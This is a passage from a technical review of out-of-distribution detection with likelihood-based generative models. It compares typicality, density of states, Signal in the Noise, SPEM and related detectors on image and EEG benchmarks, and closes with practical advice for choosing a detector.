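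| Standard deviation of −log p(x) | 39 | 53 |

The variances average to one, so |x|² has the same mean under both distributions, and the entropy gap exactly cancels the divergence. This is the earlier example of correlated pairs, written in rotated coordinates.

The scores from Q spread slightly more widely, which gives the typicality test an AUROC of about 0.59. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of familiar inputs, the test detects between 5% and 6% of unfamiliar ones. Larger batches do not help, because the variation in both averages shrinks at the same rate. But the average squared value over the first half of the coordinates easily separates the distributions. It is close to 1 for familiar inputs and close to 1.9 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of about 25 standard deviations.

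Some inputs score as more typical than almost any real sample. The vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has |x|² = 3,072, so its distance from the average score is zero. If the data were images centred on mid-grey, this vector would be a plain image one standard deviation brighter than the mean. The typicality test accepts this image, although it rejects the plain grey image at the mode.

According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the test can fail if the typical set of Q lies inside the model's typical set. A model with higher entropy can have a larger typical set, which can make this more likely.

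### Why every score has a blind spot

The earlier result of Zhang and colleagues, that every single-number score misses some unfamiliar distribution, comes from constructing such a distribution, Q. Each sample from Q is made by drawing a familiar input and replacing it with another that has the same score, always chosen from only some of the inputs that share it. Scores under Q therefore have exactly the same distribution as scores of familiar inputs, so any threshold flags the same share of both, which is no better than guessing. The construction only requires that different inputs share scores, as they do when a detector reduces thousands of pixel values to one number. It does not show that a deployed system will ever encounter Q.

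In Zhang and colleagues' two-dimensional example, P is a standard Gaussian, and Q is obtained by moving each sample from P onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. Each sample keeps the same log-density under P, so neither raw likelihood nor typicality can distinguish Q from P. They add that typicality is no better than chance whenever raw likelihood is no better than chance. This is true if the likelihood scores have the same distribution for samples from P and Q, but an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this. In the 3,072-dimensional example, raw likelihood has an AUROC of about 0.5, while typicality has one of 0.59.

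Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For example, if 100 independent digits are each a one with probability 0.75 and otherwise a zero, the most likely sequence is all ones. It is not typical, because typical sequences contain about 75 ones. Replacing one of the typical set's 75-ones sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, since the all-ones sequence is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as likely as the sequence it replaces. The typical set's high probability and small size therefore cannot justify flagging the all-ones sequence instead of the 75-ones sequence.

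The argument is correct, but a user may have other reasons to choose the typical set. A broken sensor could easily produce 100 ones, while few faults would produce any particular irregular sequence. The typical set is useful if the likely unfamiliar data are unusually regular, but that is an assumption about Q and doesn't follow from P. The set also depends on the coordinates. In coordinates that make P uniform on a cube, the typicality test can't flag any input in the cube.

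Zhang and colleagues expect the test to help in practice, even though they attribute the reversal to model error. If a model wrongly gives unfamiliar images very high likelihoods, those likelihoods will be further from the training average than those of new images from the training distribution. A two-sided test can therefore detect the unfamiliar images, whatever caused their high likelihoods. This means the test's success on SVHN is not evidence that a perfect model would also give house numbers high likelihoods.

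The two-sided test can perform worse than raw likelihood when raw likelihood already works. For Glow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, Morningstar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.990 for raw likelihood and 0.970 for single-input typicality. The test also gives poor scores to simple in-distribution images. Bomatter and colleagues found that the least typical images under their CIFAR-10 model were mostly plain photographs from CIFAR-10 itself.

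### Measuring several properties at once

The Gaussian example suggests measuring more than one property of an input. Density of states estimation, the method of Morningstar and colleagues, does this with quantities the trained model already provides. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that have the same value of a quantity such as energy.

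For Glow, the method computes the log-likelihood and its two parts, the latent log-density and the stretching term, for the training images and fits a smooth density curve to each of the three quantities. A new input's score is the sum of the logarithms of the three curves at its values, so an input scores low if any of its values was rare in training. A second version replaces the curves with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a joint boundary around the training values.

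This helped with the CelebA model, whose likelihoods for faces and CIFAR-10 images overlap. The two parts of the log-likelihood differ between faces and CIFAR-10 images, but the differences largely cancel in the sum. The AUROC on this pair was 0.634 for single-input typicality, 0.861 for the density curves and 0.949 for the support vector machine. Adding the logarithms of separate curves treats the three quantities as independent, although one is the sum of the other two. The support vector machine does not need that assumption, which may explain its advantage.

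The improvement has not carried over to newer models. Bomatter and colleagues applied the density curves to a flow-matching model of CelebA and found an AUROC of 0.717 against CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.728 of raw likelihood. Across twelve pairs of datasets, Javid and colleagues report an average of 0.693 for density of states and 0.701 for typicality, compared with 0.897 for their own diffusion-based detector. Splitting the likelihood into parts helps only if those parts differ between the training data and the unfamiliar data, which depends on the model.

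Wang and colleagues test for unexplained structure instead. They treat an image as a sequence of values, predict each value from the ones before it, and subtract the prediction. For familiar images, the rescaled errors should be white noise, with unit variance and no correlation with each other. The predictor only has to estimate the average of each value given the earlier ones, which is easier than estimating the whole density.

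The test uses the Box–Pierce statistic:

B = n (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

where ρ_l is the correlation between errors l places apart. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, B averages about L. With n = 3,072 and L = 10, a correlation of 0.1 at a single distance adds about 31 to a statistic that normally averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4.5. For images, Wang and colleagues use only the distances that compare pixels in the same column, because the others mostly add noise.

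Checking for correlation between errors can reveal a problem that a typicality test misses. For example, suppose the errors are constructed to repeat every two places and have a mean square of exactly 1. A typicality test based on the sum of squares does not flag them, but their correlation at distance two is close to 1.

They also applied the test with a multivariate Gaussian fitted to pixels, a very simple model whose predictions are linear. The table gives AUROCs against SVHN.

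| Gaussian model of | Raw likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The reversal therefore does not require a deep network. Wang and colleagues conclude that high likelihoods for unfamiliar images are not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. The Gaussian result is weak support for this, because a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs. The result is a more serious problem for the benchmarks, because if linear correlations between pixels can separate these datasets, a high AUROC does not show that a detector recognises what the images depict.

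Raw likelihood sometimes outperforms the white noise test. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the linear version of the test scored 0.67, while the raw likelihood of the same Gaussian scored 0.77.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach relies on the idea that separately trained models should agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi, in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), proposed scoring an input by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

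WAIC(x) = average of log p_θ(x) over the models − variance of log p_θ(x) over the models

Inputs with low scores count as unfamiliar. The average log-likelihood still includes the full entropy of the unfamiliar data, so the variance term has to outweigh that effect. In the original Glow experiment, SVHN scored about 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10. Even if the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, their log-likelihoods for an SVHN house number would need a standard deviation of about 48 nats to close that gap. That is only 0.02 bits per dimension, so the correction could work, but the models may not disagree by that much. The ranking also depends on the units, because changing from nats to bits multiplies the average by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08.

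The evidence for WAIC is inconsistent. Choi and colleagues reported lower WAIC scores for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this with five Glow models, even after matching the optimiser and early stopping. For this pair, Morningstar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.143, Bomatter and colleagues 0.332, and Javid and colleagues 0.760. Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances for the two datasets overlapped heavily, and they suspect that flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow. If so, better training would weaken the signal that WAIC depends on.

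### Testing the latent vector for noise

Signal in the Noise (Bomatter et al., 2026) applies a statistical test to the flow's latent vector z instead of using the likelihood. If the model is perfect and the image is familiar, z is a sample from N(0, I), so its 3,072 values are independent draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. A single image therefore provides thousands of values to test.

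The detector makes two measurements. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the values have a standard Gaussian distribution:

A = −n − Σ ((2i − 1)/n) [log Φ(z_(i)) + log(1 − Φ(z_(n+1−i)))]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n, z_(i) is the i-th smallest value in z, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t. A large result means that the mean, the variance or the shape is wrong. The other measurement looks for correlations between values. It computes the power spectrum of z, which gives the strength of each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The ratio is about 1 for white noise and higher if repeating patterns make some frequencies stronger than others.

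To combine the measurements, the detector converts each to its percentile among held-out familiar images and keeps the higher percentile. An input therefore counts as suspicious if either measurement is unusual.

This design has a clear advantage over typicality because it tests for the divergence term in the decomposition without adding the entropy H[Q]. An invertible map leaves the divergence unchanged, so the divergence between the latent vectors of Q and N(0, I) is exactly KL(Q‖P_θ). Comparing z with Gaussian noise can therefore reveal this divergence, but the two measurements detect only some of the ways z can differ from noise.

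The Gaussian example illustrates both points if the flow leaves its input unchanged, so that z = x. When half the coordinates have variance 1.9 and the rest 0.1, the pooled values are not Gaussian, and the Anderson–Darling statistic detects this. In the version with correlated pairs, every value is standard Gaussian, but the correlation shows up in the spectrum if the partners are adjacent. If they are scattered at random through the vector, the spectrum is almost flat and the test has little to detect, although the divergence is still 1,275 nats.

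On real images, the detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.946, compared with 0.790 for typicality and 0.802 for density of states under the same flow. With the two datasets swapped, the detector scored 0.986. Its weakest result was 0.671, for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues then used CIFAR-10 images artificially damaged in 19 ways as the unfamiliar data. The table shows results for four kinds of damage and the average over all 19.

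| Damage | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Average of 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Noise raises entropy and blur removes detail, so each clearly shifts the likelihood, and a two-sided test can detect a shift in either direction. JPEG compression leaves the likelihoods close to those of the original images, so a typicality test can't detect it, but the compression does produce patterns in the latent vector.

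Bomatter and colleagues claim strict control of false alarms, but their theorem bounds the false-alarm rate by the chosen rate plus an error that shrinks as the number of calibration images grows. With 5,000 calibration images and a chosen rate of 5%, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 20%. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 stayed close to the chosen ones, much closer than the theorem guarantees. The theorem covers only familiar data from the same source as the calibration images, and it does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

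They also claim that the detector has no complexity bias. They plotted each detector's scores for CIFAR-10 test images against the images' PNG file sizes. Raw likelihood, typicality and density of states all depended strongly on file size, but Signal in the Noise did not. Complexity still affected the most extreme scores, however. Large patches of constant background remained visible in the latent vectors, and the Anderson–Darling statistic flagged such images even when they came from CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the network's failure to turn plain regions into Gaussian noise.

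The detector therefore shows no general trend with complexity, but it does penalise some very plain images. This could explain part of its success against SVHN, because some of the house numbers it flags have plain backgrounds. It can't explain the result for the model trained on SVHN, though, because the unfamiliar images there are CIFAR-10 photographs, which are more complex than the house numbers.

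## Choosing a detector when the entropy order is unknown

Someone who cannot predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like also cannot predict whether they will have more or less entropy than the training data. This matters because most corrections target simple unfamiliar data, and raw likelihood often works well when the unfamiliar data are complex. A benchmark of only the well-known reversals would not reveal any harm a correction does on other dataset pairs. Kim and Yoon avoided this problem by testing every pair of datasets in both directions.

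### Ten pairs, one flow

The table compares the AUROCs of raw likelihood and five other scores for ResFlow models trained on each familiar dataset. Four of the scores are corrections described earlier: PNG complexity, typicality of the latent vector's length, typicality of the likelihood, and the ratio to a flow trained on damaged images. The fifth, the mixture score from Osada and colleagues, fits a three-part Gaussian mixture to the latent log-density and PNG length of familiar images and flags inputs with low density under it.

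| Trained on | Tested against | Raw | Complexity | Latent typicality | Typicality | Ratio | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.855 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.405 |
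| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.207 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.849 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.685 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.006 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.992 |

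Every score falls below chance on at least one pair. The corrections greatly improve detection when SVHN is the unfamiliar dataset, although the ratio still falls below chance for the CelebA model. When SVHN is the familiar dataset, raw likelihood is nearly perfect and the corrections reduce performance only slightly.

Replacing raw likelihood with complexity or the ratio does the most harm on MNIST against FashionMNIST, where the score falls from 0.979 to 0.341 with complexity and 0.087 with the ratio. A ratio detector screening inputs to a digit classifier would usually rank a picture of a shirt as more familiar than a real digit. Pictures of clothing tend to have longer PNG files than digits, so the complexity correction raises their scores by more, often above those of digits. For the ratio, the condition derived earlier suggests that the damaged-image flow fitted clothing especially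 badly compared with the main flow.

Latent typicality does even worse, at 0.006. In 99.4% of pairs, the clothing image's latent vector was closer than the digit's to the shell of radius √n. A perfect flow would map digits near that shell, so the trained flow must have put many of them elsewhere. Ordinary typicality, which takes its centre from familiar data instead of theory, scores 0.969.

Kim and Yoon describe the first five pairs in the table as widely recognised failures of likelihood. With their models, two of the five are not reversed. Raw likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.880 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.635 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Applying typicality to the CelebA pair because of its reputation would have lowered the AUROC to 0.363.

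### The harm moves when the flow changes

Kim and Yoon repeated the comparison with Glow. Of the pairs that raw likelihood ordered correctly, the next table shows the five whose results changed most under the ratio or the complexity correction.

| Trained on | Tested against | Raw, ResFlow | Raw, Glow | Complexity, ResFlow | Complexity, Glow | Ratio, ResFlow | Ratio, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
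| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.971 | 0.087 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.964 | 0.108 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.602 | 0.942 | 0.140 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.616 | 0.996 | 0.155 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.741 | 0.574 | 0.756 | 0.183 | 0.515 |

With Glow, both corrections work on MNIST against FashionMNIST but make detection much worse for the SVHN models. The datasets' entropies don't depend on the flow, so the entropy order alone cannot predict where a correction will do harm. A published result for one flow is therefore a poor guide to another, even on the same images.

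Typicality is also less dependable than the ResFlow results suggest. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it drops from 0.887 with ResFlow to 0.493 with Glow.

The mixture has the highest average of the six scores with both flows, 0.859 with ResFlow and 0.884 with Glow. Its lowest result with Glow is 0.617. Using two properties of an image seems safer than adding one correction to its likelihood, but the evidence is narrow. Six of the ten pairs include SVHN, so the average mostly reflects how a detector handles images of house numbers.

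### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon's own method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), tries to work whichever dataset has more entropy. It builds on their finding that noise lowers the scores of house numbers. A detector cannot add noise only to unfamiliar inputs, because it does not know which they are, so SPEM uses similarity to the training images as a guide:

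1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Cap unusually large feature values and store the resulting vectors.
2. Extract the features of a new image in the same way and find λ, its highest cosine similarity to any stored vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the image. Kim and Yoon set α to 0.4 for ResFlow.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image and flag low values.

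An image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. At a similarity of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.16, or about 41 levels. For pure Gaussian noise, that fourfold increase adds 2 bits of entropy per dimension, nearly twice SVHN's original lead in log-likelihood under Glow.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound on the familiar data's average lead after this step. Let P′ and Q′ be the noisy versions of P and Q, with noise levels σ_P and σ_Q that can vary between images. Then

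E_P′[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q′[log p_θ(x)] ≥ (n/2) log[(e^(2H[Q]/n) + 2πe G) / (2πe V)] − KL(P′‖P_θ)

G is the geometric mean of σ_Q², and V is the geometric mean of ν_i + E[σ_P²], where the ν_i are the eigenvalues of P's covariance matrix, which are the variances of P along its main directions. More noise on unfamiliar images raises the guaranteed lead, while more noise on familiar images raises V and usually worsens the model's fit to them.

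Like the proof of the earlier theorem, this one drops KL(Q′‖P_θ) and uses the same inequality for the entropy of Q′. It then replaces the entropy of P′ with that of a Gaussian, the highest possible for the same covariance. This can make the bound very loose for photographs, whose entropy may be far below the Gaussian value. The theorem also assumes that the noise level is independent of the image, whereas SPEM computes it from the image. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that this assumption is an idealisation.

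The earlier Gaussian example shows that noise corrects the likelihood order only if similarity already separates the two kinds of data, so that the unfamiliar data receive more noise. The model is N(0, I), the unfamiliar data come from N(0, 0.25 I), and their expected log-likelihood starts 1,152 nats above that of the familiar data. Adding equal noise to both leaves this gap unchanged. If the familiar data receive noise of variance 0.1, the unfamiliar data need noise of variance above 0.85 to correct the order (the bound guarantees a correction from 0.855).

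### How much the flow contributes

As a control, Kim and Yoon dropped the flow and used λ itself as the score. They also tested a variant, SPEM-noise, which discards the image after computing λ and gives the flow only the noise. The table includes nearest neighbours, a standard detector that they ran on features from the same network.

| Trained on | Tested against | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity alone | Nearest neighbours |
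|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 | 0.9712 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 | 0.8668 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 | 0.9934 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 | 0.9450 |

On the other six pairs, all four detectors score above 0.998. SPEM beats similarity alone on only one of the ten pairs, by 0.0003.

Kim and Yoon find it striking that meaningless noise works as well as the image, and they conclude that entropy, more than content, governs the order of the likelihoods. The experiment supports the claim that a flow gives noisier inputs lower scores. But the noise-only score depends on the image only through λ, and in thousands of dimensions the strength of the noise varies very little from one draw to the next. If the flow's score falls steadily as the noise increases, SPEM-noise therefore sorts images almost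 entirely by λ. Its AUROCs are all within 0.007 of those for λ.

The Gaussian example also shows why discarding the image can help. If the image is kept, its original reversal of 1,152 nats counteracts the correction, and discarding the image removes exactly that amount. If the narrow distribution is the familiar one, discarding the image instead removes a correct lead of 4,608 nats. Kim and Yoon prove a more general version for smooth log-densities, in which the change equals the original reversal plus or minus a term that grows with the noise.

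They reply to the comparison with λ that similarity was too accurate to leave room for improvement. They therefore tested models trained on SVHN with random similarities in place of the real ones. These averaged 0.65 for familiar images and 0.60 for unfamiliar images, both with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Tested against | Weakened similarity | SPEM with weakened similarity | Raw likelihood |
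|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.759 | 0.816 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.999 |

SPEM beats the weakened similarity score, so the flow can contribute something. However, raw likelihood was nearly perfect on all three pairs, and adding noise according to a poor similarity score removed most of that advantage. The test also leaves out the reversed pairs, where the flow's bias would work against the correction.

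A second test used real similarities and handwritten digits with 15 kinds of damage. SPEM's largest gain over similarity alone was 0.009, on brightness changes, and its largest loss was 0.020, on scale changes. Both methods scored about 0.62 on rotated digits. Kim and Yoon point out that SPEM tends to gain on damage that changes entropy and to lose on geometric changes, which fits their theory, but 13 of the 15 differences are below 0.004.

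The SPEM paper does not claim that SPEM is better than similarity alone, and it treats raw likelihood on the same flow as the fair comparison for its theory. Similarity is the more relevant comparison for someone choosing a detector, because anyone able to run SPEM already has λ and could skip the flow.

### Brain recordings with known faults

Outside photography, a single model can face unfamiliar data of both kinds. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments from 19 channels, or 3,800 values per segment. They created unfamiliar data by adding faults to the test recordings, of the kind a clinic might introduce by accident. The table shows AUROCs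 for TUAB, a hospital collection with more than 2,300 participants.

| Change to the recording | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz filtered out | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
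| Frequencies below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Voltages measured relative to electrode Cz | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

With the same model and the same familiar data, raw likelihood ranks one fault almost perfectly backwards and detects another very well. A second hospital's recordings gave even more extreme figures, 0.007 for the 15 Hz filter and 0.992 for the change of reference electrode. The segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat, like the constant images in earlier experiments. Collecting more familiar data does not solve the problem, because more training data made raw likelihood worse at detecting the 200 Hz recordings.

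The decomposition explains some of these differences. Filtering out high frequencies shrinks part of the signal and lowers its entropy. Reordering the channels in a fixed way doesn't change the entropy, and choosing a new order at random for each segment adds at most log(19!), or 39 nats. The lower average likelihood of shuffled recordings must therefore come almost entirely from divergence. The change of reference probably stands out because the training recordings use the average of all channels as their reference, so their 19 values add up to zero at every moment. When the reference is Cz, they generally don't.

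Signal in the Noise, which tests whether the flow turns an input into Gaussian noise, has the highest AUROC in every row. On the second hospital's recordings, however, density of states was slightly better for the 15 Hz filter and for the changes of reference. Bomatter helped develop Signal in the Noise, so an independent test would be valuable.

The study also measured how much detection helps a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on unmodified segments but 67.5% on an equal mix of unmodified and 200 Hz segments. Using Signal in the Noise to reject segments restored accuracy on the remaining ones to 80.7%. Rejecting low-confidence predictions instead raised it only to 69.3%. Using both rules gave 84.1%, because low confidence still identified difficult cases among the familiar recordings.

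### Reconstruction error has a similar problem

Replacing likelihood with reconstruction error does not avoid the question of simplicity. Javid and colleagues split the difference between the average errors at one noise level, for a denoiser that is perfect on the familiar data:

average error on Q − average error on P = (U_Q − U_P) + mismatch

U_Q is the uncertainty about a clean image from Q that remains when an ideal denoiser for Q has only the noisy version, and U_P is the same quantity for P. The mismatch compares the gradients of the two noisy log-densities and is never negative. If unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, U_Q − U_P is negative and can outweigh the mismatch. The formula resembles the split into an entropy gap and a divergence, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy.

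The DUO detector combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly features inside the denoising network respond to small changes in the input. It chooses its settings using only familiar data. Over twelve pairs of image datasets, covering both directions, its average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.817 for an earlier detector based on reconstruction error alone, 0.584 for a diffusion model's likelihood, and 0.576 for that likelihood corrected for complexity. DUO was weak on some pairs, but its lowest AUROC, 0.544 for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, was still above chance.

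### What to choose

The advice below is an inference from this evidence, and none of these studies tested it as a procedure.

Knowing how a system fails can suggest whether entropy will rise or fall. Blur, blank frames and disconnected sensors make data simpler, so raw likelihood is dangerous and a two-sided test such as typicality is a reasonable start. If the likely problem is electrical noise or clutter, raw likelihood may be enough, and subtracting a reference adds a risk without an obvious benefit. When both kinds of failure are possible, a detector that measures several properties is safer than a correction in one direction. The Gaussian mixture over two statistics and Signal in the Noise are the best-supported choices here if only a flow is available.

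A likelihood ratio against a reference model is worth trying if the reference has the same architecture as the main model and its training data include material like the probable unfamiliar inputs. For a fine-tuned language model, the base model often meets both conditions. Training the reference on damaged copies of the familiar data works much less well (0.087 for MNIST and 0.108 for SVHN under Glow). Using a compressor as the reference takes little compute, but the results depend on how well its format suits both datasets.

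**Single inputs or batches.** Testing a batch can reveal a shift too small to see in one input, but it can also flag the model's own errors as a shift. Bhumika K and colleagues measured both effects on five tabular datasets, with thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. The table compares the typicality test with theirs, which uses likelihoods from many nodes of a probabilistic circuit.

| Inputs per batch | Typicality, shifts detected | Typicality, false alarms | Circuit test, shifts detected | Circuit test, false alarms |
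|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 5% | 72% | 7% |
| 100 | 61% | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 75% | 100% | 18% |

False alarms on real familiar data rise with batch size because the thresholds come from the model instead of real data. A larger batch reduces the random variation but leaves the model's error unchanged, so the error eventually exceeds the threshold. On full-resolution MNIST, the circuit test's false-alarm rate reached 82% with batches of 1,000 inputs. A user with spare familiar data should set the threshold on real batches of the size the system will receive, as the original typicality test did. For single inputs, the circuit test is useless on these tables, where it detects shifts about as often as it raises false alarms. It does better on MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, detecting 42% of single unfamiliar inputs with 10% false alarms, but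 typicality detects 62% with a slightly lower false-alarm rate.

Raw likelihood is a sensible first choice for tables with fewer than about 100 features, because it did well on the 47 datasets described earlier. It is riskier for images and long signals. Dimension is only a rough guide, though, because likelihood also works on many high-dimensional datasets when the unfamiliar data are more complex than the training data.

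**Pretrained features.** If a pretrained network suits the data, feature similarity or nearest neighbours should be tried before any density model. These methods are simple to run, and on Kim and Yoon's ten pairs they matched SPEM or came close. They can miss differences that the features do not represent. ImageNet features barely distinguished rotated digits from upright ones, and the earlier results on tissue images showed that the choice of encoder can matter a lot. If simple distances do not work well enough, a density model of the features is another option.

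Two detectors with different weaknesses can run side by side, flagging an input if either score is unusual. The combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two individual rates, so setting each at 2.5% keeps the total within 5%.

### Checks to run first

Four easy checks could reveal the failures described above. They are also inferences from the evidence, and a detector that passes them may still fail on other data.

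1. **Test both directions.** Find one stand-in dataset that is simpler than the familiar data and one that is more complex, and test the detector on both. Where there is enough data, also train on the stand-in and swap the roles. Use the actual architecture, because Kim and Yoon's corrections harmed different pairs under ResFlow and Glow.
2. **Score constant inputs.** For images, use plain pictures at every brightness from black to white, since typicality can reject one grey level and accept another. For signals, use flat segments at several values. If these inputs score as highly familiar, the detector probably still rewards simplicity.
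3. **Compare the scores with compressed length.** Do this on held-out familiar data and look for a correlation. A strong one means that the detector largely sorts inputs by complexity. Plot the values too, because a two-sided test can give low scores to both the simplest and the most complex inputs while the overall correlation stays near zero.
4. **Check the assumptions on familiar data.** Before using latent typicality, confirm that held-out latent vectors have lengths near √n. Before using a ratio, confirm that the main model gives held-out familiar data a higher likelihood than the reference does.
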